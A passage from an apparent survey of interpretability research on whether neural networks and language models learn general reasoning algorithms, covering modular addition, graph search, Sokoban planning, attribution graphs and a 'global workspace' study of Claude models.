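This formula accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies from the network, its accuracy fell to chance. When they removed all the other frequencies instead, its accuracy improved slightly. These results are good evidence that the network learned an algorithm, though one that only adds modulo 113. The training data contained sums and answers but no angles.

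They also tracked the mechanism during training. It grew gradually while accuracy on unseen pairs was still low, so for a time the network contained both stored answers and a general procedure. The sudden improvement came later, when weight decay (a part of the training program that keeps shrinking the weights) removed the stored answers. Without any pressure towards smaller weights, grokking did not occur.

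### The clock and the pizza

Other networks seemed to add differently. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks to add modulo 59 and called the method above the clock algorithm. In a transformer whose attention was fixed, so that it always weighted the two numbers equally, they found a rival that they called the pizza algorithm. It also places a and b on a circle but then takes the point halfway between them. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to work out which slice of the pizza the midpoint is in. The score for c is then

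|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor makes the pizza algorithm less reliable when a and b are far apart on the circle. On an ordinary clock face, 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8, so both pairs have their midpoint at the centre even though their sums differ. The network compensated by using several circles, on which different pairs are opposite. It was right 32.8% of the time with one circle and 91.4% with three. On each circle, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the network's scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula.

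Two later papers argue that the two algorithms are essentially the same. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) compares both to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, each neuron responds to a group of numbers that are close together on its circle, and the answer is the number that fits the groups on all the circles. The number of circles needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. The paper reports this pattern in networks with one to four layers, with and without attention.

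Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, then compared hundreds of trained networks and also examined two that Zhong and colleagues had published. The networks thought to use the clock stored the same kind of midpoint as the pizza networks, and they conclude that the clock "does not occur naturally in practice". If so, Nanda and colleagues were right about the circles and roughly right about the final scores, but wrong about a step in between. Finding this out took more than two years, even for a one-layer network whose weights could all be inspected. All of these researchers agree that the networks use a general procedure, though they disagree about which one.

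In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain how such a procedure arises. They trained a simple network with 512 neurons to add modulo 23. Each neuron ended up with a single frequency and, on its own, gave a noisy signal. But neurons that shared a frequency had their waves shifted by different amounts, spread evenly around the circle, so their errors cancelled when the network added up their signals. They prove, for a simplified version of the network, that the frequency that starts out strongest and best aligned in each neuron grows exponentially faster than the rest. The random starting weights therefore determine which frequencies the network will use.

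### Backward chaining in a tree

Modular addition is not reasoning in the ordinary sense, since it has no chain of conclusions. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) studied a task that has one. They gave a six-layer transformer the links of a branching tree with 16 nodes, in shuffled order, together with the top node and a goal at the end of one of the branches. The network had to write the path from the top to the goal. After training on 150,000 trees, a small fraction of those possible, it got the whole path right for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

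To take the first step down, the network has to know which branch leads to the goal. Searching from the top means trying several branches, but each node has only one parent, so going up from the goal involves no choices. The network goes up:

1. The first layer attaches each node's parent to it and copies the goal to the position where the network will write its answer.
2. Each later layer finds the parent of the node it has reached and adds it to the path.

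This is backward chaining, with nodes in place of statements and links in place of rules. The training data did not require this method, because there is only one path between two nodes, so any search method would have produced the same examples.

Brinkmann and colleagues tested this account by swapping attention outputs between trees. If the third layer looks up the node two levels above the goal, its attention output should be interchangeable between two trees that have the same node in that position, even if they differ everywhere else. These swaps left the network's performance almost unchanged on paths of up to five links, the longest that five layers can trace.

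On longer paths the network also climbs from several other nodes at the same time, stores these partial paths at positions in the text that it doesn't otherwise need, and joins them up. When the experimenters overwrote the stored paths, predictions got worse for goals more than five links away but hardly changed for nearer ones. The last two layers also make the network more likely to choose children of the current node that have children of their own, which is often a good guess when the goal is far away. So the network has an algorithm for short paths and partly relies on a heuristic for long ones, as the limit on a single forward pass would suggest. Brinkmann and colleagues analysed only inputs that listed the links from the bottom of the tree upwards, and they warn that their result does not show that transformers can reason in general.

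The network in this experiment wrote only the path. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) proves that ordinary training can produce a network that writes out its working, first the path from the goal to the top and then the same path in reverse.

### Search in larger graphs

Searching backwards through a tree involves no choices, because each node has only one parent. In a general network of links, a node can have several parents as well as several children, so a search in either direction can take wrong turns. Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, gave small transformers a set of one-way links, a start and a goal, and trained them to name the next node on a path to the goal. This task is equivalent to finding a proof using rules with one condition each. They repeated the experiment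 with sentences such as "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus" and got similar results.

The training data made a large difference. Randomly generated graphs rarely require the network to look more than one or two steps ahead. A six-layer network trained on 883 million of them did badly when it had to look further, even at distances it had sometimes seen in training. Saparov and colleagues also built a balanced training set in which every distance was equally common and the shortcuts they knew of did not help. A network trained on this set was almost perfect on all the test graphs.

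Saparov and colleagues found that the network searches from every node at once. Each node's position stores a set of nodes that can be reached from it, and each layer merges these sets, so the sets can double in size with each layer. The same analysis found no such algorithm in a network with random weights, a check that some alignment maps fail. However, the merging was often slower than it could have been. A network trained to look up to 12 steps ahead could look 13 or 14 steps ahead but no further. The researchers explain that it had more layers than it needed for the training graphs, so training did not push it to merge as fast as possible.

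Even with balanced data, the proportion of training runs in which a network of fixed size learned the task fell towards zero as the graphs grew. On graphs of up to 31 nodes, bigger networks reached mediocre performance sooner, but needed about as many examples as small ones to get past it. Having the networks write out their steps helped only in part. Three layers were enough to learn to continue a depth-first search, which follows one path to its end and then goes back to the last untried branch. But learning still became harder as the graphs grew, and bigger networks did not make it easier.

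Saparov and colleagues took this as a sign that making transformers larger will not produce robust search. But their networks were tiny and started from random weights. They concede that much larger networks, training that moves from easy problems to hard ones, or a design that repeats the same layers might succeed.

### Two-step questions and variables

The networks described so far were given all the information they needed in the input. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) studied questions that depend on two facts stored in the network's weights. A composition question uses one fact to find the next, such as where the author of a book was born. A comparison question looks up two facts separately, such as the ages of two people, and compares them. Transformers learned to answer both kinds without writing out intermediate steps, but only through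 grokking, which means they learned to do so long after they had fitted the training data.

Comparison still worked on out-of-distribution tests, but composition did not. A likely reason is the order of the lookups. A comparison can retrieve both facts at the same time, in the same layers. In a composition, the second lookup depends on the first, so it happens in later layers, where a fact stored only in the early layers isn't available. This explanation fits the remedy that Wang and colleagues suggest, which is to let layers share the facts they store. The failure in composition also shows that grokking can produce a procedure that works for some facts and not for others. Forward chaining does not have this problem, because it reads all its rules from the same list in every round.

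*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026), a follow-up, weakens the link between grokking and reasoning. It tested a transformer that uses the same weights in several layers. On familiar kinds of questions, networks that had not grokked followed the same steps as networks that had. According to the paper, the structure for two-step reasoning forms first, and grokking then connects memorised facts to it. It also reports that a network can grok without using this general mechanism, and can acquire the mechanism without grokking. A late jump in accuracy is therefore not enough to show that a network has switched from stored answers to an algorithm.

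Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, tested an ability that Fodor and Pylyshyn thought neural networks would lack unless someone built it in, which is keeping track of what stands for what. The network read short programs and had to give the value of one variable. For example:

a = 7
b = 3
c = b
d = c

To find d, the network has to trace d to c, c to b, and b to 3. The line about a is a distraction. The actual programs had chains of up to four steps, as well as entire chains that were irrelevant to the answer.

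The network went through three phases in training. At first it output numbers at random. It then favoured assignments near the start of the program, a heuristic that would suggest 7 in the example. Finally it learned to follow the chain systematically, tracking the variables from layer to layer. Ordinary programming languages store each variable at an address in memory, but the transformer's design includes no such addresses. If training had stopped in the middle phase, the network would have seemed to show that transformers learn only shortcuts.

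### Planning in Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a warehouse onto marked squares. The player can't pull, so a box in a corner is stuck for good, and planning ahead helps. Programs that play such games usually contain a hand-written search procedure. Researchers at FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, studied a network without one. It learned by model-free reinforcement learning, which rewards good play but gives the network neither a simulator for trying out moves nor instructions for planning. The network is recurrent, meaning it runs the same layers at every move and keeps its internal state between moves.

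Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that this internal state contains a plan, which predicts the network's actions about 50 moves ahead and causally affects them. The plan gets longer and better over the first few moves. At the start of a level, the network sometimes walks in circles, which gives it more time to compute before it commits to a course of action, and training rewarded this behaviour. The researchers also got the network to solve much larger puzzles than it had trained on.

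A year later, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explained part of the mechanism. The network's state includes several grids of numbers, with one number for each square of the warehouse. Some of these grids stand for a direction, and a high number on a square means that a box there will be pushed in that direction. The weights that connect the grids encode how each push changes a box's position. The network uses these weights to extend its plans forwards from the boxes and backwards from the marked squares, and negative numbers mark the obstacles.

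A programmer would recognise this as a search from both ends. It is the best example so far of a learned algorithm for planning, though Taufeeque and colleagues have worked out only part of it. The architecture helped the network learn this algorithm, because it applies the same weights to every square and at every step. Once training has found a rule for extending a path by one square, the rule works everywhere and as often as needed. A standard transformer has different weights in each layer, so it has to learn such a rule several times over.

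### Conditions that favour an algorithm

Both groups trained transformers on deduction problems, but Zhang and colleagues found that theirs learned heuristics, while Saparov and colleagues found that theirs learned an algorithm. The main difference was the data. If a shortcut gives the right answer on nearly all the training examples, training has little to correct, and Saparov and colleagues removed the shortcuts they could think of. Zhang and colleagues were right that nobody can remove every cue, but the results with balanced graphs suggest that this isn't necessary, and it may be enough to make the remaining cues less useful than the algorithm. The comparison is not exact, because rules with several conditions make SimpleLogic harder. Ordinary text also isn't balanced in this way, so success with balanced data does not show what pre-training on ordinary text will produce.

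Examples that are too hard can also favour shortcuts. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, studied networks trained to decide whether two nodes are connected. They prove that a simplified transformer with L layers can do this exactly if no two connected nodes are more than 3^L links apart (9 links for two layers, 27 for three). If most of the training graphs are within this limit, the network learns the exact algorithm. Graphs beyond the limit push it towards a heuristic based on how many links each node has. In experiments, leaving out the graphs beyond the limit led standard transformers to learn the exact algorithm too. Overly hard examples can't explain the SimpleLogic result, because those problems took at most six rounds and the network had room for ten.

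Training on easy examples may be enough for a transformer to solve harder test problems. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) describes a transformer trained by reinforcement learning and rewarded only for the result, not for the steps. Its training problems took at most four steps along a chain, but it solved every test problem, including some that took up to 11 steps, by following the chain. The paper's theory requires that a sufficient share of the training problems take only a few steps. The chains were simple and lacked the branches that made search hard for the models Saparov and colleagues studied.

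Networks can learn a procedure that fails on kinds of sentences missing from their training data. *Propositional Logic for Probing Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that transformers gave correct outputs for 94% of new logical sentences when these resembled the training sentences. But when the experimenters left out of the training data every sentence in which "not" applied directly to an "or", none of the architectures they tried could handle even "not (a or b)". The networks had seen both words in other combinations, and a procedure that worked out the meaning of a sentence from its parts would have succeeded, so they must have learned something narrower.

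Changes to the architecture can help with this kind of failure. Ma, Gordon and colleagues (2026) observe in *Making Transformers Logical* that transformers tend to fit a simple function that connects the examples they have seen, which is often the wrong function for a logical problem. They added a mask that restricts which positions attention can use. On tasks with true and false values, this was often enough for near-perfect answers on unseen kinds of input, and in arithmetic the networks needed fewer examples. The mask is not an explicitly programmed reasoning algorithm, because it contains no rule of inference or order of steps. But it does build in some of its designers' knowledge about the structure of logic, which the network no longer has to learn from the data.

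## Studies of the internal workings of pre-trained language models

Language models learn from ordinary text rather than carefully balanced data, so researchers have to examine the trained models to find out what they have learned. This is much harder than examining a one-layer network, because even the smaller language models have billions of weights and use the same weights for arithmetic, geography and poetry.

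### Reading and changing internal states

The simplest method is probing. Researchers record a model's internal vectors on many problems and train a small classifier to predict something from them, such as the answer. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, did this with Llama3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights and 32 layers, using problems like "226 − 68 =". The classifier could predict the answer reliably only from the last position in the text, and only from the 16th layer onwards. A successful probe shows that the vectors contain the information, but the model might not use it.

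Patching tests whether a model uses the information in a component. It is an interchange intervention, but researchers often do it before they have any algorithm in mind, to find out which components matter. Nikankin and colleagues ran the model on "226 − 68 =", replaced the output of one component with its output on "21 + 17 =", and measured how far the probabilities moved from 158 towards 38. Only a few attention heads (attention operations that a layer runs in parallel) mattered. These heads copied the numbers and the operator to the last position, where the small networks in the later layers worked out the answer. When the researchers replaced the activity of every other component with its average, the model kept 96% of its performance on their measure.

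### Attribution graphs

Probing and patching work best when researchers already know what to look for. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method from Anthropic that also helps researchers identify what to look for. It addresses the common problem that a single neuron in a large model often responds to several unrelated things.

1. Train a substitute for the small networks in the model's layers. It consists of units called features, and its training rewards it for reproducing the original outputs with as few active features as possible. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at a typical token. Many respond to something recognisable, such as a number that ends in 6.
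2. Put the substitute into the model in place of those networks. This gives the replacement model.
3. For one particular prompt, add back whatever the substitute gets wrong and copy the original model's attention patterns. The result now gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.
4. Draw a graph with an arrow from each active feature to the later features it affects. The strength of the arrow from s to t is the activity of s times the weight of the connection between them, and the arrows into a feature add up to its total input.
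5. Remove the weak parts of the graph. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and loses about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explained.
6. Suppress or swap features in the original model and check whether its answer changes as the graph predicts.

The last step is essential because the replacement model may reach the same output in a different way. Without the corrections in the third step, the best replacement for a smaller, 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original in only half of the test passages, which the researchers had picked because the original was right but not very confident on them. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the replacement model's outputs had an average error of about 22%. The graphs also don't show why the model attends to one word and not another, because the researchers took the attention patterns as given.

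In a companion study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. They got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published successful cases. Their examples show that a mechanism exists in the model, but not how often the model uses it.

### Three accounts of addition

Addition is a good test case because everyone agrees on what a correct procedure is and three groups have studied it in different ways.

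Nikankin and colleagues studied how single neurons contribute to arithmetic in four open models with 6 to 70 billion weights. About 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to get the arithmetic right. Each tended to respond to a simple pattern. For example, one neuron was active on subtraction problems with answers between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of numbers in that range. Others responded when the first number was even, or when one of the numbers was in a certain range. On "226 − 68 =", many such neurons raise the score of 158 a little, and together they make it the top answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

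The researchers sorted 91% of the important neurons into types of heuristic, then switched off one type at a time. On problems that fitted the switched-off pattern, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95%, a larger drop than on other problems. It did not fall to zero, partly because several other types still supported the right answer. The researchers also examined Pythia-6.9B at different stages of training. The heuristics accumulated gradually, and switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage tested. They therefore found no sign that the heuristics had replaced an earlier method, or of a sudden switch like the one in networks that grok.

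Two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, also appear in the second study, which reached a different conclusion. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from the vectors that stand for numbers. They found that these vectors lie roughly on a helix, a spiral that goes round in circles while moving steadily in one direction. Up to a linear transformation, the vector for a number a consists of

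a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The first part gives the size of the number, and the rest place it on four circles. To add two numbers, the model would turn each circle by both angles, as in the clock algorithm for modular addition. This is what it would do with 36 + 59:

| Circle | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Total, without full turns | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The sum is odd |
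| T = 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| T = 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| T = 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | It ends in 95 |

As in modular addition, the extra circles guard against small errors. Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on the circle for T = 100, but 36 degrees apart on the circle for T = 10.

To test whether the model uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the vector for one number with the point on the helix that stood for another. In GPT-J this raised the score of the new sum by 7.21 at the best layer, compared with 8.34 for copying the other number's whole vector and 3.09 for a polynomial curve with as many terms. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no such effect, so the result does not come from an overly flexible map.

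Kantamneni and Tegmark also traced the steps through GPT-J's 28 layers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two helices to the last position. The feed-forward networks in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. But they could not determine how the model combines the two helices into one. They suspect that it uses the trigonometric identities of the clock algorithm. Later research disputed this step in small networks, so finding circles in a language model does not establish how the model combines them.

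The third study used attribution graphs for "36+59=" in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Ameisen and colleagues found two main paths:

- One path works with rough sizes. Features for "about 36" and "about 60" activate a feature for a sum of about 92.
- The other works with last digits. Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature for that combination, which activates one for "the sum ends in 5".

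The later layers combine the rough estimate with the last digit, 5, and answer 95. The estimate doesn't have to be very accurate, because any value from 91 to 99 is closer to 95 than to any other number ending in 5.

The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" works like an entry in an addition table, and the model has to have something of the kind. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total is above zero. Let f(x, y) be the total for x + y. Since each number contributes separately,

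f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

If a feature is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so at least one term on the right is also positive. The feature must then be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. So no feature can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers, and the model needs an intermediate step.

Suppressing the features for "ends in 6" changed the answer to 98, which is about the right size but has the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91, although by the same logic it should have given 92. So the paths for size and last digit are separable, but the last-digit path does not behave exactly like a table with an entry removed.

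Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. The attribution graph for this conversation contained the same features as before and no carrying. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition from explanations people had written, and learned to add separately. A model's description of its method is therefore poor evidence about the algorithm it runs.

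### Whether the three accounts conflict

Much of the difference comes from what each group examined. A neuron that is active whenever the sum ends in 5 belongs in Nikankin and colleagues' bag of heuristics, but it also follows a wave with a period of 10, which is one of Kantamneni and Tegmark's circles. When Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the inputs of GPT-J's most important neurons as sums of such waves, GPT-J kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs. Ameisen and colleagues write that their findings broadly agree with the bag of heuristics, and they regard the helix as a complementary description. The helix is an incomplete description, though, because some of Ameisen and colleagues' features respond to sums that begin with a particular digit, which waves with these periods cannot represent.

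The groups disagree about whether the whole process is an algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues think it is not, because each neuron follows its own simple rule and the combination makes mistakes. The first reason is weak, because a procedure made of partial clues can be right on all inputs. For example, "the sum ends in 5" is a partial result, and it is correct for every pair of numbers ending in 6 and 9. If a rough estimate is always within five of the true sum, the estimate and the last digit together determine the answer. The networks trained on modular addition also combine several partial clues, and nobody doubts that they have a general procedure.

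GPT-J correctly added two numbers below 100 in 80.5% of cases, Pythia-6.9B in 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B in 98.0%. To see what had gone wrong in the other cases, Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 right answers with 50 wrong ones in Llama3-8B. The problems it got wrong had more relevant heuristics, but these gave the right answer less support in total. The errors therefore look more like the result of a noisy procedure than of missing heuristics, though the difference in support was small.

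On the scale from stored answers to general procedures, the two oldest models are at grade 2 (a collection of heuristics) for addition. They are wrong too often for grade 3 (an algorithm for one task), unless someone can show that their mistakes are noise in an otherwise correct procedure. Kantamneni and Tegmark's account would put Llama3.1-8B at grade 3, but the helix for the sum had a weaker effect in that model than in the other two, and they suspect that it also uses other methods. Claude 3.5 Haiku is between grades 2 and 3. Its two paths could together form a correct procedure, but the intervention on "ends in 9" did not have the effect it should have if they did.

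Haiku also uses one part of this procedure in texts that do not look like arithmetic. Lindsey and colleagues searched ordinary text for places where the feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was active. They found it in a table of astronomical measurements, where one measurement began at minute 6 and the earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the model predicted that this one would end at minute 45. They also found it in a list of references, where the model was predicting the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The correct year is 1995, which is 36 years after 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the predicted year changed to 1998. This step therefore passes the kind of test that grade 4 requires. Lindsey and colleagues don't know how the model recognises that these texts call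 for addition.

### Two-step recall

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". A person would first work out that the state is Texas. The model might also go through this step, or it might link Dallas directly to Austin because the two appeared together so often in its training data.

The attribution graph contained both routes. In one, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and these combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". In the other, Dallas contributes to "Austin" directly. The researchers tested the first route in three ways:

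- When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became weaker, and the model named the capital of another state.
- When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, the model completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital.
- When they suppressed Texas and activated the features for California, which they had found using a sentence about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

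The third test is the most informative. Dallas was still in the sentence, so a model that relied only on the direct association would have kept answering "Austin". The middle step therefore causally affects the answer, at least for this sentence. When the researchers swapped in a place that is not a US state, they sometimes had to activate its features much more strongly to change the answer, which pushed the model further from its normal states.

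The same method works in other languages. When asked in English, French or Chinese for the opposite of "small", the model used many of the same features for the word's meaning and for the operation of finding an opposite. In all three versions, Lindsey and colleagues replaced the features for finding an opposite with features for finding a synonym, taken from an English prompt. The model then gave a synonym of "small" in the right language each time, which suggests that it has one operation that works across languages. This swap also required unnaturally strong activity, about six times the features' level in the original prompt.

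Some intermediate results concern words the model has not written yet. Given a first line of verse ending in "grab it", the model activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" before starting the next line, which it ended with "rabbit". In a sample of 25 poems, injecting features for a different final word made the new line end with that word 70% of the time. The researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model does not always plan or because the replacement model missed the relevant features.

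### Turning words into variables

In the capital example, the model could still be relying on connections it has learned between particular places. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, chose a task in which the words' meanings are no help. The model sees two examples of a pattern and has to complete a third:

lamp cup lamp
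rope moon rope
tree salt ?

Llama3-70B solved 95% of a set of problems that required it to complete a three-word pattern, with random tokens as the words. In one version the pattern is ABA, so the last word repeats the first, and a sequence that starts with "tree" also ends with "tree". In the other version the pattern is ABB, so the last word repeats the second.

Yang and colleagues found three kinds of attention head, which work one after the other:

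1. Symbol abstraction heads, in the early layers, compare the words in each example. At the second "lamp", they find the first one and record that this position repeats the first word. What they pass on is mainly the word's place in the pattern, A or B, and not the word.
2. Symbolic induction heads, in the middle layers, look at the ends of the two complete examples and predict that an A comes next.
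3. Retrieval heads, in the later layers, look up which word is A in the third example and produce "tree".

Programmers will recognise the last step, in which a program uses a variable to look up a value.

Yang and colleagues tested whether the first two kinds of head work with variables rather than words, using pairs of problems with the same answer. One is the problem above. The other swaps the words in each pair and follows the ABB pattern: "cup lamp lamp", "moon rope rope", "salt tree ?". The answer to both is "tree", which is A in the first problem and B in the second. If the heads passed on the word "tree", moving their output from the second problem to the first would change nothing. If they passed on "B", the model should now answer "salt", the B of the first problem. The outputs of the identified heads pushed the model towards "salt".

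The model also needs these heads. As the researchers switched off more of any one kind, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. To get the same effect with other heads in the same layers, they had to switch off nearly all of them.

The variables are not perfectly abstract. The outputs of the first two kinds of head depended mostly on a word's role, but they also contained some information about which word it was. Yang and colleagues suggest that this could explain why irrelevant content affects language models' reasoning, as it does people's. The mechanism is therefore an approximate version of the symbol system that Fodor and Pylyshyn thought necessary, although nobody programmed it. The transformer's design helps such a mechanism form, because attention compares positions with one another and keeps the basis of the comparison separate from the information it retrieves.

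A follow-up study, *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026), looked for the same mechanism in a model that the researchers trained themselves. Three heads in the model's first layer had the attention patterns, representations and causal effects of symbol abstraction heads. The mechanism is therefore not unique to Llama3-70B, though the tasks in both studies used about the simplest possible abstract rule.

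### A workspace for unspoken words

In July 2026 Anthropic researchers published a broader study of intermediate results, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, mostly using Claude Sonnet 4.5. It starts from the global workspace theory of the human brain, according to which a small part of the brain's activity is available to many processes at once. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* credits this version of the theory to Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux. The researchers investigated whether language models have a similar shared store that their reasoning depends on. They take no position on whether models have experiences.

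Their tool, the Jacobian lens, finds out which words an internal vector disposes the model to say, either now or later in the text. For each layer ℓ, they calculate how a small change in the vector h at that layer would change the final layer, and average this over a thousand passages. The result is a table of numbers, J. They then apply the model's usual last step to J·h instead of the final vector:

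scores for each word = W · norm(J · h)

Here norm rescales the vector, and W is the model's own table for turning vectors into scores. In the middle layers, the highest-scoring words often appear in neither the question nor the answer. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider". When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6.

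The researchers could now repeat the Dallas experiment on a larger scale. They used 50 questions with an unspoken middle step and replaced that step with a random alternative of the same kind. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the answer that fitted the replacement in 54% of cases, and Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 each did so in 70%. Swapping the middle step took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer did, as it should if the model works out the answer from the middle step. This is evidence against the possibility that the direction for "spider" simply contained some of the answer "8". The failures, 30% of cases even in the larger models, could mean that the model used a direct association or that the lens captured the middle step badly.

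The lens also shows the intermediate results of longer calculations in order. When Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing anything down, 21 reached the top of the list first, then 42 in later layers, and 49 only near the end. Patching confirmed that the values mattered at these depths. As with forward chaining in a single pass, a long enough calculation would need more layers than the model has.

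These word-like directions are only a small part of what the model represents. In a test with 90 two-step questions, the researchers split each representation of the middle step into a word-like part, which the lens could express, and a remainder. The word-like part accounted for about 10% to 15% of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer as predicted in 61% of cases. Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of cases, and in only 6% when the researchers stopped the change from spreading to the word-like part.

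Many tasks do not depend on this part. Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish while the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its internal states. When they asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, its answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish. Removing the ten strongest word directions at each position had almost no effect on multiple-choice questions or on finding answers in a text, while heavy removal brought accuracy on two-step questions close to zero. Anthropic writes in a summary that the model "still interacted normally". Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its working, presumably because it no longer had to hold the intermediate results internally.

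These models therefore seem to use two kinds of process. Much of their fluent text comes from processing that never uses the word-like part, and studying only that processing could suggest that the models merely associate. Questions that need an unstated intermediate result depend on a representation that several operations can use. When the researchers replaced France with China in this representation, the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent all changed to match. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and number words, such swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled their strength. They worked best for countries and badly for number words. This is partial evidence for grade 4, because the same internal state has the predicted effect in several operations, but only about half the time even at double strength.

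Most of this evidence comes from a company studying its own models, whose weights outsiders cannot inspect. But the Jacobian lens also works on open models, and *J-Space*, an article on the Hugging Face website, reproduces a small example on one of them.

### What the studies have not examined

The accounts of addition cover numbers that the model processes as single tokens. Some models split numbers into separate digits, so they must have a further procedure for combining them, and may use something closer to the schoolbook method, which needs separate digits. Researchers have also traced arithmetic neuron by neuron only in models much smaller and older than the best current ones, and Kantamneni and Tegmark warn that models of different sizes may learn different algorithms.

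The Jacobian lens is designed to find concepts that correspond to a single token. It can show "spider" but may miss an intermediate result that takes a phrase to express, such as "r follows from p". This limits its use for studying deduction, where the intermediate results are usually statements.

None of these experiments follows a model through a chain of if–then rules with several conditions. Two-step recall is the closest, but each step retrieves a fact the model learned in training, while the puzzle about t supplies its rules in the prompt. In the ABA task, the model must find a rule in the prompt, but it applies that rule only once.

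## Behavioural tests that alter the problem or the written steps

Anyone can test a language model without looking inside it by giving it a puzzle made of if–then rules, changing part of the puzzle and comparing the answers. If the model uses a general procedure, it should still solve the puzzle after a change that leaves the method of solution the same. Researchers can also keep the problem the same and change the steps the model writes before it answers.

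### What these tests can show

Take the puzzle about t again, with p and q as the given facts. Forward chaining and the shortcut that answers yes whenever t is the conclusion of some rule respond to changes as follows:

| Change | Forward chaining | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Rename all the letters | Yes (right) | Yes (right) |
| Put the rules in a different order | Yes (right) | Yes (right) |
| Add the irrelevant rule "if u then v" | Yes (right) | Yes (right) |
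| Remove the fact q | No (right) | Yes (wrong) |

The shortcut still works after any change that leaves the answer the same, so passing such a test rules out only heuristics that depend on what the experimenters changed.

A failure rules out more than a success does. If renaming the letters makes a model answer wrongly, the model as a whole is not following a procedure that is right on every puzzle of this kind. But the fault may lie in how it reads the question or writes out the answer, rather than in the steps between. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) makes this point about tests that add irrelevant text, noting that the researchers who ran them agree about the behaviour but did not find out which part of the model fails.

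### New names and numbers in school problems

GSM8K is a public collection of more than 8,000 school mathematics problems that need only the four basic operations. By 2024 many models did well on it, but some may have seen the test questions in training. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) therefore turned 100 of the questions into templates, with blanks for the names and numbers, and generated 50 versions of each. It tested 25 models on the resulting 50 sets of 100 questions.

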